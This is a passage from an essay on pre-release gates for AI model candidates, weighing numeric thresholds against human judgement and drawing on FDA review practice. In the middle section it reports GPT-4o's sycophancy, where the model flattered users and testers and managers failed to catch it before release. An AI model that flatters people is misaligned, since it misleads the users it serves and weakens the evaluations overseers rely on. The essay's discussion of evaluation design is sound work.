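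The log is little help here, because a candidate that never reaches users leaves no live sessions. The developer can replay conversations with the withheld version, record its gains next to its losses, set a time limit for the review, and consider a restricted release. But every team can find some gain to set against a loss, so before anyone sees the candidate's results, the written rule should state which improvements may offset a drop and by how much.

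### The case for keeping the gate

Critics of threshold gates have a good case. A gate covers only what somebody chose to measure, encourages people to optimise for the number, and makes a release look safer than the evidence warrants. Lambert argues that researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings, and quotes Jeff Bezos's advice that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because people are measuring the wrong thing.

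Defenders of thresholds can reply that judgement without a threshold fails too. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its managers judged wrongly, although people often describe the case as one of choosing numbers over judgement. The testers' judgement was also imperfect. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Even a crude sycophancy test with a written limit might have forced somebody to read the transcripts.

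Judgement also leaves less of a record than a gate does. A developer can measure a gate's false alarms with null tests and its misses with planted faults, and can see from the dates whether anyone moved the limit. Developers can measure how often "it felt fine" is wrong only if people write down their judgements before they know the outcome.

The FDA's approach combines a numerical threshold with human judgement, as a review gate does. This is the strongest form of threshold gate because the number only triggers a review, and people make the decision. Reviews take time and staff, though, and can be out of proportion to the problem. BioPharm International argues that the court's conclusions in the Barr case and the FDA's later actions turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. A developer who demanded a full investigation of every 5-point drop in every minor measure could make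 the same mistake.
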